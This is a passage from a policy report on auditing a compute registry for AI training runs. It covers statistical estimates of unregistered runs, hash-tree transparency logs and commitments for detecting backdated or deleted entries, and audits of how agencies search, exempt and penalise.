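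Tips should not go into the outside list for the two-list estimate. People report runs because they are missing from the registry, so tips are not a fair sample of all runs. Adding three tips about unregistered runs to the list of 50 would raise the estimated total from 100 to 106, although the auditor had found only three more runs. The auditor should investigate tips separately and add confirmed cases to the count of known omissions.

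Whistleblowers should be able to send tips directly to the auditor. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, but the same office also handles developers' notifications. If such an office is captured, it can ignore tips as well as late filings.

### When a project avoids both lists

The two-list estimate is weakest against a developer who hides on purpose. In the example, outsiders found 40 of the 80 registered runs, which is half. The formula assumes that they also found half of the unregistered runs. They found ten, so it adds ten more. If unregistered runs are harder to find, the same two lists fit a much larger total:

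| Share of unregistered runs that outsiders found | Unregistered runs | Runs on neither list | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| One quarter | 40 | 30 | 120 |
| One tenth | 100 | 90 | 180 |

The auditor can't tell from the two lists which row is right. In the extreme case, some projects register nothing, publish nothing and use data centres that nobody has noticed. Whether there were 30 or 300 such runs on top of the estimated 100, the lists would still contain 80 and 50 runs, with 40 on both, and the estimate would still be 100. If the matches are right and the outside list contains no tips, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

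An auditor who can read the registry's confidential entries can make a better guess about hidden runs. Some registered runs never led to a public model, so outsiders had about as little evidence of them as they would of a hidden run. Suppose the registry has 25 such runs and the outside list includes only three, or 12%. If the ten unregistered runs on the outside list were equally hard to find, there would be about 83 unregistered runs in all. This is still a guess, because the developers of registered runs were not trying to deceive anyone, but the auditor should publish it next to the estimate of 20.

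A third list helps if it depends on different evidence. For example, a project that publishes nothing still uses electricity, and one that generates its own power may still rent chips. With three lists, a statistician can test whether two of them overlap more than chance would explain and correct for it, though no number of lists will reveal a project that avoids all of them.

The chip balance can set an upper limit on some of the hidden activity. For example, 50,000 unaccounted-for H100s could complete at most about 63 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. This limit is loose and does not cover secret runs on registered chips. For those, the auditor needs the registered sites' chip-hour records.

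### What audits of government AI registers found

The closest precedents are audits of the registers in which governments list their own AI systems. These registers also depend on what others report.

The Dutch audit came closest to using a second list. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they used or had tried out in the past five years. It chose organisations whose work affects citizens and businesses, and interviewed 11 of them. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems in total. Only 22 of these (5%) were in the national Algorithm Register, according to the full report in Dutch, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

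The 5% does not measure compliance, because the rules did not require every system to be in the register. The 433 systems included 167 experiments, 141 that the organisations had stopped using, and only 120 in use. If all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register contained 18% of the systems in use. The organisations rated only 30 systems as high-risk, and the 5% does not show how many of those were in the register.

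The Court of Audit relied on what the organisations reported and did not check whether it was correct or complete, so the real number of systems could be higher. A few organisations were not sure whether they were using AI that the EU had decided to ban. The auditors also noticed that organisations have an incentive not to rate a system as high-risk, which lets them avoid the strictest rules. A developer whose training run is close to a compute threshold has a similar incentive to give a low estimate of the compute used.

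The Dutch register grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to figures the state secretary gave parliament in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He thought it too early for a legal duty to register, but he had asked the central government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. That test should be more informative than the growth in numbers, which includes algorithms that are not AI and entries from local government.

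The American audit, the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mainly examined what agencies had already reported. It compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with federal guidance. Three agencies reported no uses of AI. The other 20 reported a total of 1,241, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Five agencies gave full information on every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as a missing contact or stage of development, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

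This method is good at finding blank fields, but an agency that filled in every field for ten systems and left out another ten could still have looked complete. GAO also found that gaps remained in the newer inventory that the Department of Homeland Security submitted in March 2024.

In a 2025 follow-up on generative AI, GAO found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 AI uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. The agencies may have used more AI, reported it more fully, or both. Auditors would need a second list for each year to tell which.

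In the United Kingdom, a parliamentary committee used little more than a count of published records to press the government on transparency. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments and many other public bodies must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences public decisions or deals directly with the public. The Committee of Public Accounts' *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found only 33 records as of January 2025. The committee could compare this with an earlier National Audit Office survey, in which 70% of responding public bodies were piloting or planning AI tools. Because the survey counted bodies rather than tools that needed a record, the comparison suggested that records were missing but couldn't show how many. The committee asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which oversees the standard, to report on compliance within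 six months.

After that, ministers gave different counts. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in July that there were over 70 records, while Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, said in November that there were over 36. Murray may have used an old figure, but without dated copies of the website, an outsider could not rule out that records had disappeared.

By the committee's follow-up report in 2026, the number had reached 125. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*, the department told the committee it knew some expected cases were still missing. Only 11 records mentioned fraud. The committee again called for better compliance but, Computer Weekly reports, did not want the records to become a reference library for cyber criminals.

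The department's answer suggests that it had some idea of which records to expect. An auditor of a compute registry should ask the agency which records it expects, and request any list of companies it has contacted, reminded or decided not to pursue. Such a list could show that the agency knew of an omission and did not act on it, though the list would not be independent of the agency.

The auditors in all three cases knew whom to ask, which a compute auditor may not. The Dutch auditors could send a questionnaire to 70 named organisations, and the Americans had a fixed set of agencies to work from. These organisations belonged to the state, and the audit offices had legal powers over them. Nobody has a full list of the companies that might train a large model in a given country, and some of them may be foreign firms or shell companies with no reason to reply.

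A compute auditor can still copy the Dutch method for chip makers, cloud companies, data-centre owners and grid operators, which are fewer and harder to hide than their customers. The auditor could ask each one to list its largest customers or sites, then compare the answers. The law could require them to reply and penalise false answers.

The Dutch audit excluded military and national security uses, and GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt from the American inventory requirement. An auditor who also excludes military systems should say what that leaves out. If the fictional registry has the same exemption, the auditor's outside list will sometimes include a large data centre that the registry lawfully omits. An auditor with security clearance could confirm that the exemption applies, but one without it would have to take the agency's word that the site was military and not one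 the agency had agreed to overlook.

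## Detecting entries altered, deleted or backdated

An auditor who tells an agency about a missing training run also gives it a chance to hide the omission. The agency could add the run overnight and backdate the filing by six months. If its administrators can edit the database, the backups and the change history, they can make all three match the false date. The auditor therefore needs evidence from before the change, kept by someone outside the agency.

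Outsiders could detect altered, deleted or backdated entries if they had a full copy of the registry, but most entries are confidential. Instead, the agency can use cryptography to give outsiders a 32-byte code that commits the agency to the content of every entry without revealing any of them.

### Hashes and hash trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) hash. The same file always has the same hash, but changing a single digit in the file produces an unrelated hash.

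Two different files can in principle share a hash. Philippe, Glaser and Felten estimate in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a hash of n bits. For SHA-256 that is 2^128 attempts, which would take about ten trillion years at 10^18 attempts a second. Researchers have broken older functions with less work by finding shortcuts, and have produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Because a registry has to stay checkable for decades, the agency could combine two hash functions so that the result is safe as long as either one is.

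One hash of the whole registry would reveal any later change, but only someone with the whole registry could check it. A hash tree lets a developer check a single entry. For eight entries, E1 to E8, the agency builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair. H12 is the hash of H1 followed by H2, and the other pairs give H34, H56 and H78.
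3. It does the same again, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is the root, which the agency publishes.

Suppose the developer that filed E3 wants to know whether its entry is still in the tree. The agency sends it the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The developer hashes its own copy of E3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result equals the published root, the tree contains E3 exactly as the developer filed it.

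Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. The fictional registry has 2,000,000 chip entries, just under 2^21, so a proof needs at most 21 hashes, or about 670 bytes.

### Showing that today's list extends yesterday's

A transparency log is a list to which the agency can only add entries. Every day the agency signs and publishes the root, the number of entries and the time. It must also be able to prove that each new list begins with the whole of the old one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the specification for logs of web certificates, defines this consistency proof.

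Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The agency supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor first hashes H1234 with H56 to recompute yesterday's root and compares it with the saved one. The auditor then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678 to get today's root. If an official had changed entry E2 overnight, H1234 would be different and the agency could not produce three hashes that fit both roots. For 2,000,000 entries the proof needs at most 22 hashes.

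The agency can still add an entry today with an old date, but a proof that the log includes an entry also shows the entry's position in the list. If the late training run is entry 2,000,100, and the log had only 1,700,000 entries on the supposed filing date, the date is false. If the agency publishes roots daily, the auditor can tell to within a day when it logged an entry.

Under this system, the agency can make an honest correction simply by adding a new entry that refers to the old one and leaving the old one in place.

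### Why witnesses must compare roots

All of this works only if everyone sees the same root. A dishonest agency could keep two logs, one with the late filing and one without, and show the first to a court and the second to a researcher. Each log would pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues warn that this can defeat auditing, and that users have to trust the log unless there is some further mechanism.

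The remedy is independent witnesses, such as the national audit office, a university, a newspaper and a foreign regulator. Each witness stores the last root it saw and checks the consistency proof for the next root before signing it. Outsiders accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose a log has five witnesses. If a root needs three signatures, any two conflicting roots must share at least one signer, so one corrupt witness can be enough to let the agency keep two logs. If a root needs four signatures, the two roots must share at least three signers, and the agency would have to corrupt all of them. But the log then stops if two witnesses are offline or refuse to sign. Requiring three signatures is probably enough if the witnesses are in different countries, but requiring four is safer if the same government appoints most of them.

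### What certificate logs caught and missed

Web browsers use certificates to check that a site claiming to be google.com really is. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and public logs record them so that domain owners can spot a certificate they never asked for.

In 2015 the logs revealed a google.com certificate that Google had not requested, as SecurityWeek reported. Symantec, which had issued it, audited itself and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the knowledge of the five organisations that owned the domains. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec's second audit found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, all of which its first audit had missed.

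Many of the certificates were missing from the logs too, because Chrome then required logging only for a premium class of certificates. Sleevi thinks logging the other classes might have exposed the problem sooner. Google ordered Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

A case from 2016 is closer to the backdated training run. Browsers had begun to block SHA-1 certificates issued after 1 January 2016. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, kept issuing them but dated them December 2015. *CA/WoSign Issues* (2016), by Firefox's maker Mozilla, puts the number at probably 67. Mozilla had cryptographic proof of backdating for only three, which contained log timestamps from after 1 January. In one example, WoSign had also issued a newer-style certificate for the same domain, dated 5 January, and the backdated certificate's log timestamp was only 17 seconds earlier than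 that certificate's. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had most likely issued the two together.

Mozilla had only circumstantial evidence for most of the others. WoSign at first denied the allegations and later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body. Google (2016) announced that Chrome would not trust certificates that WoSign issued after 21 October 2016. Mozilla imposed similar sanctions and stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor.

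The logs themselves also fail, mostly by accident. In June 2021, a monitoring service run by the software engineer Andrew Ayer found that the entries in a log called Yeti 2022 did not match its signed root. A single bit was wrong in the hash of entry 65,562,066, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that the operator had already signed the root, so it could not repair the log and had to close it. Ayer's later *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Four logs had signed inconsistent roots. He traces only one failure to a security breach.

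A failed check on the fictional registry would therefore be good evidence of a fault but weak evidence of fraud, and a captured agency could blame tampering on a cosmic ray. The law should specify the response in advance. It could require the agency to freeze the damaged log, let an auditor compare it with earlier copies, and start a new log whose first entry is the last root that the witnesses signed. Browsers cope with log failures by requiring receipts from several logs. A national registry could similarly have a second body run a parallel log.

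### Secret entries and random padding

A hash doesn't hide an entry that someone can guess. Suppose the fictional agency publishes a hash of each site's name and number of accelerators. A competitor could hash each of the 150 sites' names with every number from 1 to 100,000 and look for matches. That is 15 million attempts, which a laptop can make in seconds.

The agency should therefore add a long random string to each entry before hashing it:

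commitment = hash(entry, random string).

With a 256-bit string, the competitor would have to guess both the string and the entry. To open the commitment later, the agency reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. The developer should also keep a copy of its string, because a captured agency could pretend to have lost the only copy so that nobody could check an awkward entry.

Commitments also help with data that the agency has to delete by law, for example under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act. The agency can erase the entry and the random string but leave the commitment in the log, with a dated note giving the reason. An auditor can then see that an entry was deleted, when, and under which rule.

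Outsiders can still see when each commitment appears. If only one company in the country is building a large data centre and 40,000 new chip entries appear in one week, outsiders can infer that the chips are probably that company's. The agency can reduce this leak by adding dummy entries to each day's batch, though this makes the log longer.

### An escrow for arms-control declarations

Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wants a complete list of sites at the outset, while North Korea fears that the United States could use it to choose targets for a strike. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list and then reveal it one site at a time as the talks progressed.

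One design uses a grid over the country with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points. Each point has its own leaf in a hash tree, although only 100 to 200 sites are expected. A leaf contains a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the tree does not reveal how many sites there are.

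Each commitment includes a random number from each side. Because it contains the inspectors' number, North Korea must have made the commitment after receiving that number. Each time North Korea renews a commitment, its new signature would also cover the previous one, binding the country to all the earlier ones.

If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to prove what the leaf for that point contains. Inspectors can visit later if the site is on the list, and a special inspection follows if it is not.

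The fictional registry could use the same grid for its data centres. An auditor who has found a suspicious building in satellite images would ask the agency to open the leaf for that location, and would learn nothing about other sites. The request would warn a captured agency that the building looks suspicious, but by then the agency could no longer add the site or otherwise change its answer.

### A public ledger for secret court orders

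American judges often seal the orders that let police obtain people's data from technology companies. Some of these orders stay secret because the court forgets to unseal them. Deliberate abuse happens too. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was charged with forging judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap going for about a year.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public ledger for sealed court orders for data. For each order, the judge posts a commitment and the date the seal expires. The police agency posts a commitment to its request for data, and the company posts one to its reply. When the seal expires, the court opens its commitment, and anyone can check that the published order is the original. The fictional agency could handle training-run entries the same way if it published them a year after a model's release.

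The police agency also has to show that its request matches a judge's order while both are still secret. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. If naming the order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

Frankle and colleagues built and timed these proofs on a 16-core computer. Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking one took a few milliseconds in the simplest cases and about a third of a second for a match among 1,000 orders. The files needed to make the proofs totaled hundreds of megabytes.

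The set-up for the proofs uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can prove false statements. The registry holder should therefore never run the set-up alone. Several institutions have to create the numbers jointly, and at least one must destroy its share.

A larger difficulty in applying the scheme to a registry is that it assumes the courts follow the rules and is designed mainly to check police agencies and companies. In an audit of the registry, the agency that records the entries is the suspect. Frankle and colleagues also concede that technology alone cannot make anyone log honestly. If the police and a company collude, they can post nothing or post falsehoods that agree with each other, and a registry agency and a developer could do the same.

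### Proving a total without showing its parts

The fictional agency publishes a national total of 2,000,000 accelerators but keeps the number at each site secret. It can prove that the total is the sum of the 150 site entries by using Pedersen commitments. The commitment to a number x is

C = g^x × h^r,

where r is a random number, g and h are fixed public numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Nobody may know which power of g equals h. When the auditor multiplies all 150 commitments, the exponents add up:

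C₁ × C₂ × … × C₁₅₀ = g^(x₁ + … + x₁₅₀) × h^(r₁ + … + r₁₅₀).

The agency reveals only the two sums in the exponents, and the auditor checks that they give the same product. If the site numbers add up to 2,050,000, the agency cannot pass this check with a total of 2,000,000. It could, however, add an invented site with −50,000 chips, which no real operator would notice. The agency must therefore also provide a zero-knowledge proof that none of the 150 numbers is negative. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a related combination of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check that a country's warheads stay within treaty limits.

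Measurements by Frankle and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how long proofs about SHA-256 commitments would take. Their software took a few seconds to make a proof about one short commitment, and the time grew in proportion to the size of the calculation. At 4 seconds per commitment, a proof that secretly opens 150 commitments and adds up their numbers would take about ten minutes, and one covering 2,000,000 chip entries would take about three months. Newer software is probably faster, but the agency would still do better to commit to a number for each site than to prove a total chip by chip.

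The operators can also compute the total without the agency. An operator with 12,000 chips splits that number into three random-looking shares, such as 48,210, −71,530 and 35,320, and sends one share each to a court, the audit office and a university. Each body adds up the shares it receives from all 150 operators and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to the national total, and no body learns any operator's number unless all three collude. If the operators' total is 2,050,000 and the agency's is 2,000,000, the agency may have deleted entries.

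Frankle and colleagues tested a version of this for court statistics, with 12 appeal courts receiving the shares. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, not counting the time for the judges to send their shares. They simulated all the courts on one computer, so a real network would be slower. Counting how many judges exceeded a limit took much longer, tens of minutes in the larger tests.

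### False entries, missing entries and receipts

A transparency log does not show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, so the auditor still has to check training-compute figures against hardware and job records. It also cannot reveal changes made before its first root, so an agency could hide an alteration by starting the log afterward.

The log also cannot reveal filings that were never added to it. If a developer files an entry and the agency discards it, every root and proof will still be valid. The agency should therefore give the developer a signed receipt with the time and hash of the filing. Operators of certificate logs issue such receipts, in which they promise to add a certificate within a set time, in practice 24 hours. A developer with a receipt can later demand proof that its entry is in the log. If the agency cannot provide it, the receipt is evidence that the agency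 accepted the filing but did not keep it in the log.

Six of the 23 failures in Ayer's count involved logs that issued receipts for certificates but never included the certificates. He recommends that a log issue a receipt only after it has signed and stored a new root. At the fictional agency, developers would then wait at most a day for a receipt, which they can easily tolerate.

Receipts work well for certificates because browsers require them. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (Ayer, 2018) points out that without this requirement, authorities could leave certificates they should not have issued out of the logs. A registry needs a similar incentive. McKernon and colleagues propose that business customers check a model's registration, which would provide that incentive if customers asked for the receipt and a proof of inclusion. It would not help with a model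 that the developer uses only internally, because no customer would ask.

Someone also has to check the receipts against the registry. If only 30 of the 150 data-centre operators check their entries, an agency that alters the entries of one operator at random has an 80% chance of escaping detection. An agency that knows who checks can avoid those operators. The auditor should therefore ask all 80 filers of training-run entries for their receipts, and choose data-centre operators at random. An agency can also refuse to issue a receipt, so developers should be able to file through a court or a witness instead. Receipts don't help if a developer never files, or if it helps the agency delete its entry.

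### Deposited copies and other cheap methods

A small agency may not need a hash tree. At 500 bytes an entry, the fictional registry's 2,000,000 chip entries take up about 1 gigabyte, so the agency could deposit a sealed copy with a court or parliament every month. An auditor with clearance could later compare the copies and see which entries had changed. The auditor couldn't do this with a hash alone, because it doesn't contain the old text.

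| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Daily hash of the whole registry in a newspaper | Whether a copy is the same as on that day | Only someone with a full copy can check it |
| Monthly copy held by a court | Which entries changed, and what they said before | Another place for leaks, and no record of changes within the month |
| Signed receipts held by developers | That the agency received a filing | Developers must keep and use them |
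| Transparency log with witnesses | When each entry arrived, and that it is still there | More software and more ways to fail |

Monthly copies of the registry would not reveal that an official had backdated a filing from the 25th to the 5th of the same month. Printing a hash of the registry every day would help, because a copy from the 5th would have to match the hash printed that day. The agency can save the daily copies itself and let the auditor check them later.

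The agency can protect the court's copy from theft by encrypting it and dividing the key among, for example, the court, the audit office and a parliamentary committee, so that any two of them can open it together. The agency should not hold part of the key, or it could help one of the others open and replace the copy.

For the 80 training runs, receipts, a daily hash and a monthly deposit would probably be enough, because an auditor can compare every entry with the developer's copy. A full transparency log is more useful for the chip entries, where 150 operators each need to check thousands of entries and do not want to show one another their sites.

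## Checking how the agency uses the registry

Receipts and witnessed logs can show that nobody has altered the fictional registry, but they can't show who read it or why. An auditor can look for the pattern that each form of misuse leaves, but an honest agency sometimes leaves the same pattern.

| Misuse | Pattern | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring some companies | Exemptions and waived penalties go mostly to companies with political ties | Those companies apply more often, or their breaches were smaller |
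| Leaking data | A rival uses a detail that a company gave only to the registry | The company's own staff or suppliers talked, or hackers stole the data |
| Improper searches | Officials search for one party's donors, or for a company whose rival then hires the searcher | An open case covers those companies |
| Omitting state projects | Government data centres on an outside list have no entry | The law exempts them, or a contractor registered them under its own name |

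Misuse alone does not prove capture. A clerk who sells a data centre's address is working against the agency, and a well-run agency would dismiss them. The auditor should find out what supervisors did once they knew about the misuse. Capture is the more likely explanation if they did nothing, or if the misuse keeps benefiting the same company, party or minister.

### A log of every search

The agency's software should automatically log the time of each search, the official, the search terms, the entries opened and the case number. Officials should have to type their reason for searching before the results appear, because they could easily invent a good one afterwards. The agency should add a hash of each day's searches to its transparency log.

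Officials opened chip entries 50,000 times in 2026. Checking the reason for each at three minutes apiece would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. The auditor should begin with searches that have no case number, cover many companies at once or took place before the agency opened the case they cite. The dates alone don't prove misuse, because an honest official may search first, find something odd and then open a case. The case file should show what prompted the search.

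The log may be incomplete. An official who exports the whole registry once can search the copy at home, and the log will show only the export. The auditor should ask about every large export and have staff run test searches by every available route, including backups and direct connections to the database. The auditor should then check that each search appears in the log.

### What audits of FBI searches found

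The best-documented precedent is the FBI's use of data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The data includes messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search it for a particular American.

Justice Department lawyers review samples of these searches, and the government reports violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Each year the court examines the agencies' written procedures and how the agencies follow them, according to *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. In the review that began in October 2021, the court twice extended its deadline, partly to get more information about the FBI's violations.

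The court's opinion of 21 April 2022 reported more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. FBI staff had searched for crime victims, people arrested at the George Floyd protests and suspects in the attack on the Capitol. McBrien (2023) reported in *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* that one batch search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Between late 2016 and early 2020, one part of the FBI also searched for people named in local police homicide reports, including witnesses and victims' relatives, according to Eddington (2023) in *Time to end the FBI's FISA follies*.

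Dividing the 278,000 improper searches by the total number of searches may not give an accurate error rate, because the two figures may cover different periods. Fox News dates the improper searches to the year ending November 2021. ODNI says all the violations came before fixes that the FBI introduced from the summer of 2021 through 2022. An auditor of a registry should give the dates for both figures and count both searches and companies searched, since one batch can cover thousands of names.

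The FBI changed its computer systems, training and guidance, and clarified its search procedures. The court then approved the procedures as consistent with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But it warned that if violations continued, it might substantially limit how many FBI staff could access the data.

The number of searches for Americans fell from nearly 3.4 million to about 204,000 in the year ending November 2022, according to ODNI figures in the Mammoth Times. The FBI also revised its counting method, as the privacy group EPIC's *New ODNI National Security Transparency Report Reveals Steady Increase in Section 702* (2023) notes, so figures from different years are comparable only if they use the same method. The 94% fall also does not show that the remaining searches were proper. The court reviewed the FBI again in an opinion of 11 April 2023. Common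 Dreams reported signs that the fixes were working, but the opinion also disclosed improper searches involving a US senator.

These audits worked because the searches left records and a court with access to secrets could withhold its approval. The public had to wait 13 months for a redacted copy of the 2022 opinion. A registry law could set a deadline for publishing such findings and require the agency to immediately publish the number of improper searches, even if the details must stay secret.

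### Exemptions and penalties

The fictional agency should publish every exemption, waiver and extended deadline, with its date, legal basis, reason and expiry. If a company's name must stay confidential, the agency can publish a reference number and a commitment to the name. An auditor who finds an unregistered model can then ask whether it has an exemption, and the agency cannot invent one afterwards.

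The list also needs to include refused applications. A developer that holds eight of the ten exemptions may not have been favoured. If it made 40 of the 50 applications, the agency granted a fifth of its applications and a fifth of everyone else's. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records released by a House committee chair in November 2026 showed that the US had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. An auditor would also need the refused applications to judge whether the Commerce Department treated similar buyers alike.

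Penalties allow a similar comparison. Suppose 12 developers in the fictional country each registered one training run late, and six of them had donated to the governing party. The agency fined one of the six donors and five of the six others. If the six fines had fallen at random, the chance that donors would receive no more than one is

(1 + 6 × 6) / 924 ≈ 0.04,

where 924 is the number of ways to choose six developers out of 12. The result is suspicious. If the agency had fined two donors and four others, the chance of a split at least that favourable to donors would be 28%, so this test cannot detect mild favouritism among so few companies.

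Even the 4% result may have an innocent explanation: for example, the donors may have been two days late and the others two months. The auditor should compare developers with similar delays and past records, and should define "donor" before looking at the fines, because a search through enough kinds of political tie will eventually turn up a pattern. The auditor can also remove the names from the 12 files and ask an experienced official from elsewhere to decide each case again. If that official would fine most of the donors, the agency has to explain why it did not.

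The Megaspeed investigation shows why a single case is hard to judge. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents investigated the Singaporean data-centre company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Nvidia may have influenced the decision, but agencies routinely pass suspected crimes to prosecutors, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. An auditor could check how long Commerce kept similar cases, and whether it handed any over without being contacted by a supplier's lawyers. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions.

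### Planted details that reveal leaks

A company can test for leaks without the agency's help by giving the registry a contact address that it uses nowhere else. If a competitor or a chip broker writes to that address, someone has probably passed on the filing. Developers that register in New York could do this now, because the state's published list leaves out their contact details.

The address can get out innocently. Someone may have obtained the filing lawfully through a records request, or a spammer may have guessed the address. To check for guessing, the company can set up a second, equally guessable address that it gives to nobody. If both addresses receive the same message, the registry is probably not the source.

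An auditor can also plant whole entries, such as a small data centre that does not exist. If someone tries to sell it cooling equipment, that would suggest the entry has leaked. Planted entries would distort the registry's totals, so the auditor should deposit a sealed list of them with a court beforehand. Without that list, a captured agency could also claim that the auditor had planted any false entry that embarrassed it.

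The system can identify the leaker by showing each official a slightly different version of a planted entry. Seven details with two versions each give 128 combinations, enough to tell 128 officials apart if the leaked copy includes all seven. The system should vary only what it displays, because changing the stored entries would cause the integrity checks to fail. The leaked version identifies only the account that viewed it, and another official may have used that account.

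Information may have leaked even if nobody responds to the planted entries. A rival that learns a competitor's training dates can adjust its own plans without contacting anyone, and an official who copies one real company's file won't copy the entries planted in other files.

### The government's own computing

To find state projects missing from the registry, the auditor can compare it with government budgets, procurement notices and chip makers' sales to public bodies. Suppose the fictional government has bought 60,000 accelerators and the registry lists 42,000 at state-run sites. If an auditor with security clearance confirms another 15,000 at exempt military sites, 3,000 are still unexplained. Checking their serial numbers against the registry would show whether a contractor had registered them as its own.

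The government may also rent chips from a cloud company. The registry would then correctly list the chips under that company but could omit the government's training run. An auditor who asks cloud companies for their largest customers should therefore ask them to include public bodies. Ministries should also give an auditor with security clearance a list of their exempt projects.

### The secret US framework for reviewing models

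In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new process for reviewing advanced AI models before release. It lets agencies classify models, hold companies' secrets and choose who benefits, much as a registry would. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order rules out a compulsory licence but creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

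The order does not require the agencies to publish the framework, the designations or the partners. Its duties cover developers' models, and it does not require a list of models that the government builds itself. The agencies finished the framework in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House shared the details only with participating companies and still had not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described what outsiders did not know.

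De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations have early access and that there are no published criteria for choosing them. Smaller AI companies have complained that the secrecy may give others a head start (Nolan, 2026). The same list could result from favouritism or from a sensible decision to begin with banks, power companies and others that attackers are most likely to target. An auditor would need the criteria and the names of the rejected candidates to tell which.

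The government's decision to shut down Anthropic's newest models that summer is similarly ambiguous. It used an export-control order after Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout. Two cases are too few for a statistical test, so an auditor would have to find out which other jailbreaks officials knew about and how they responded.

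Public test results have also become scarcer. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal tester of AI models, to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and says the centre was expected to keep testing internally. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd asked that the centre be allowed to publish again, noting that it had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

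No public document confirms the instruction, but later reporting supports the claim that publication stopped. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre's partners can still publish. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

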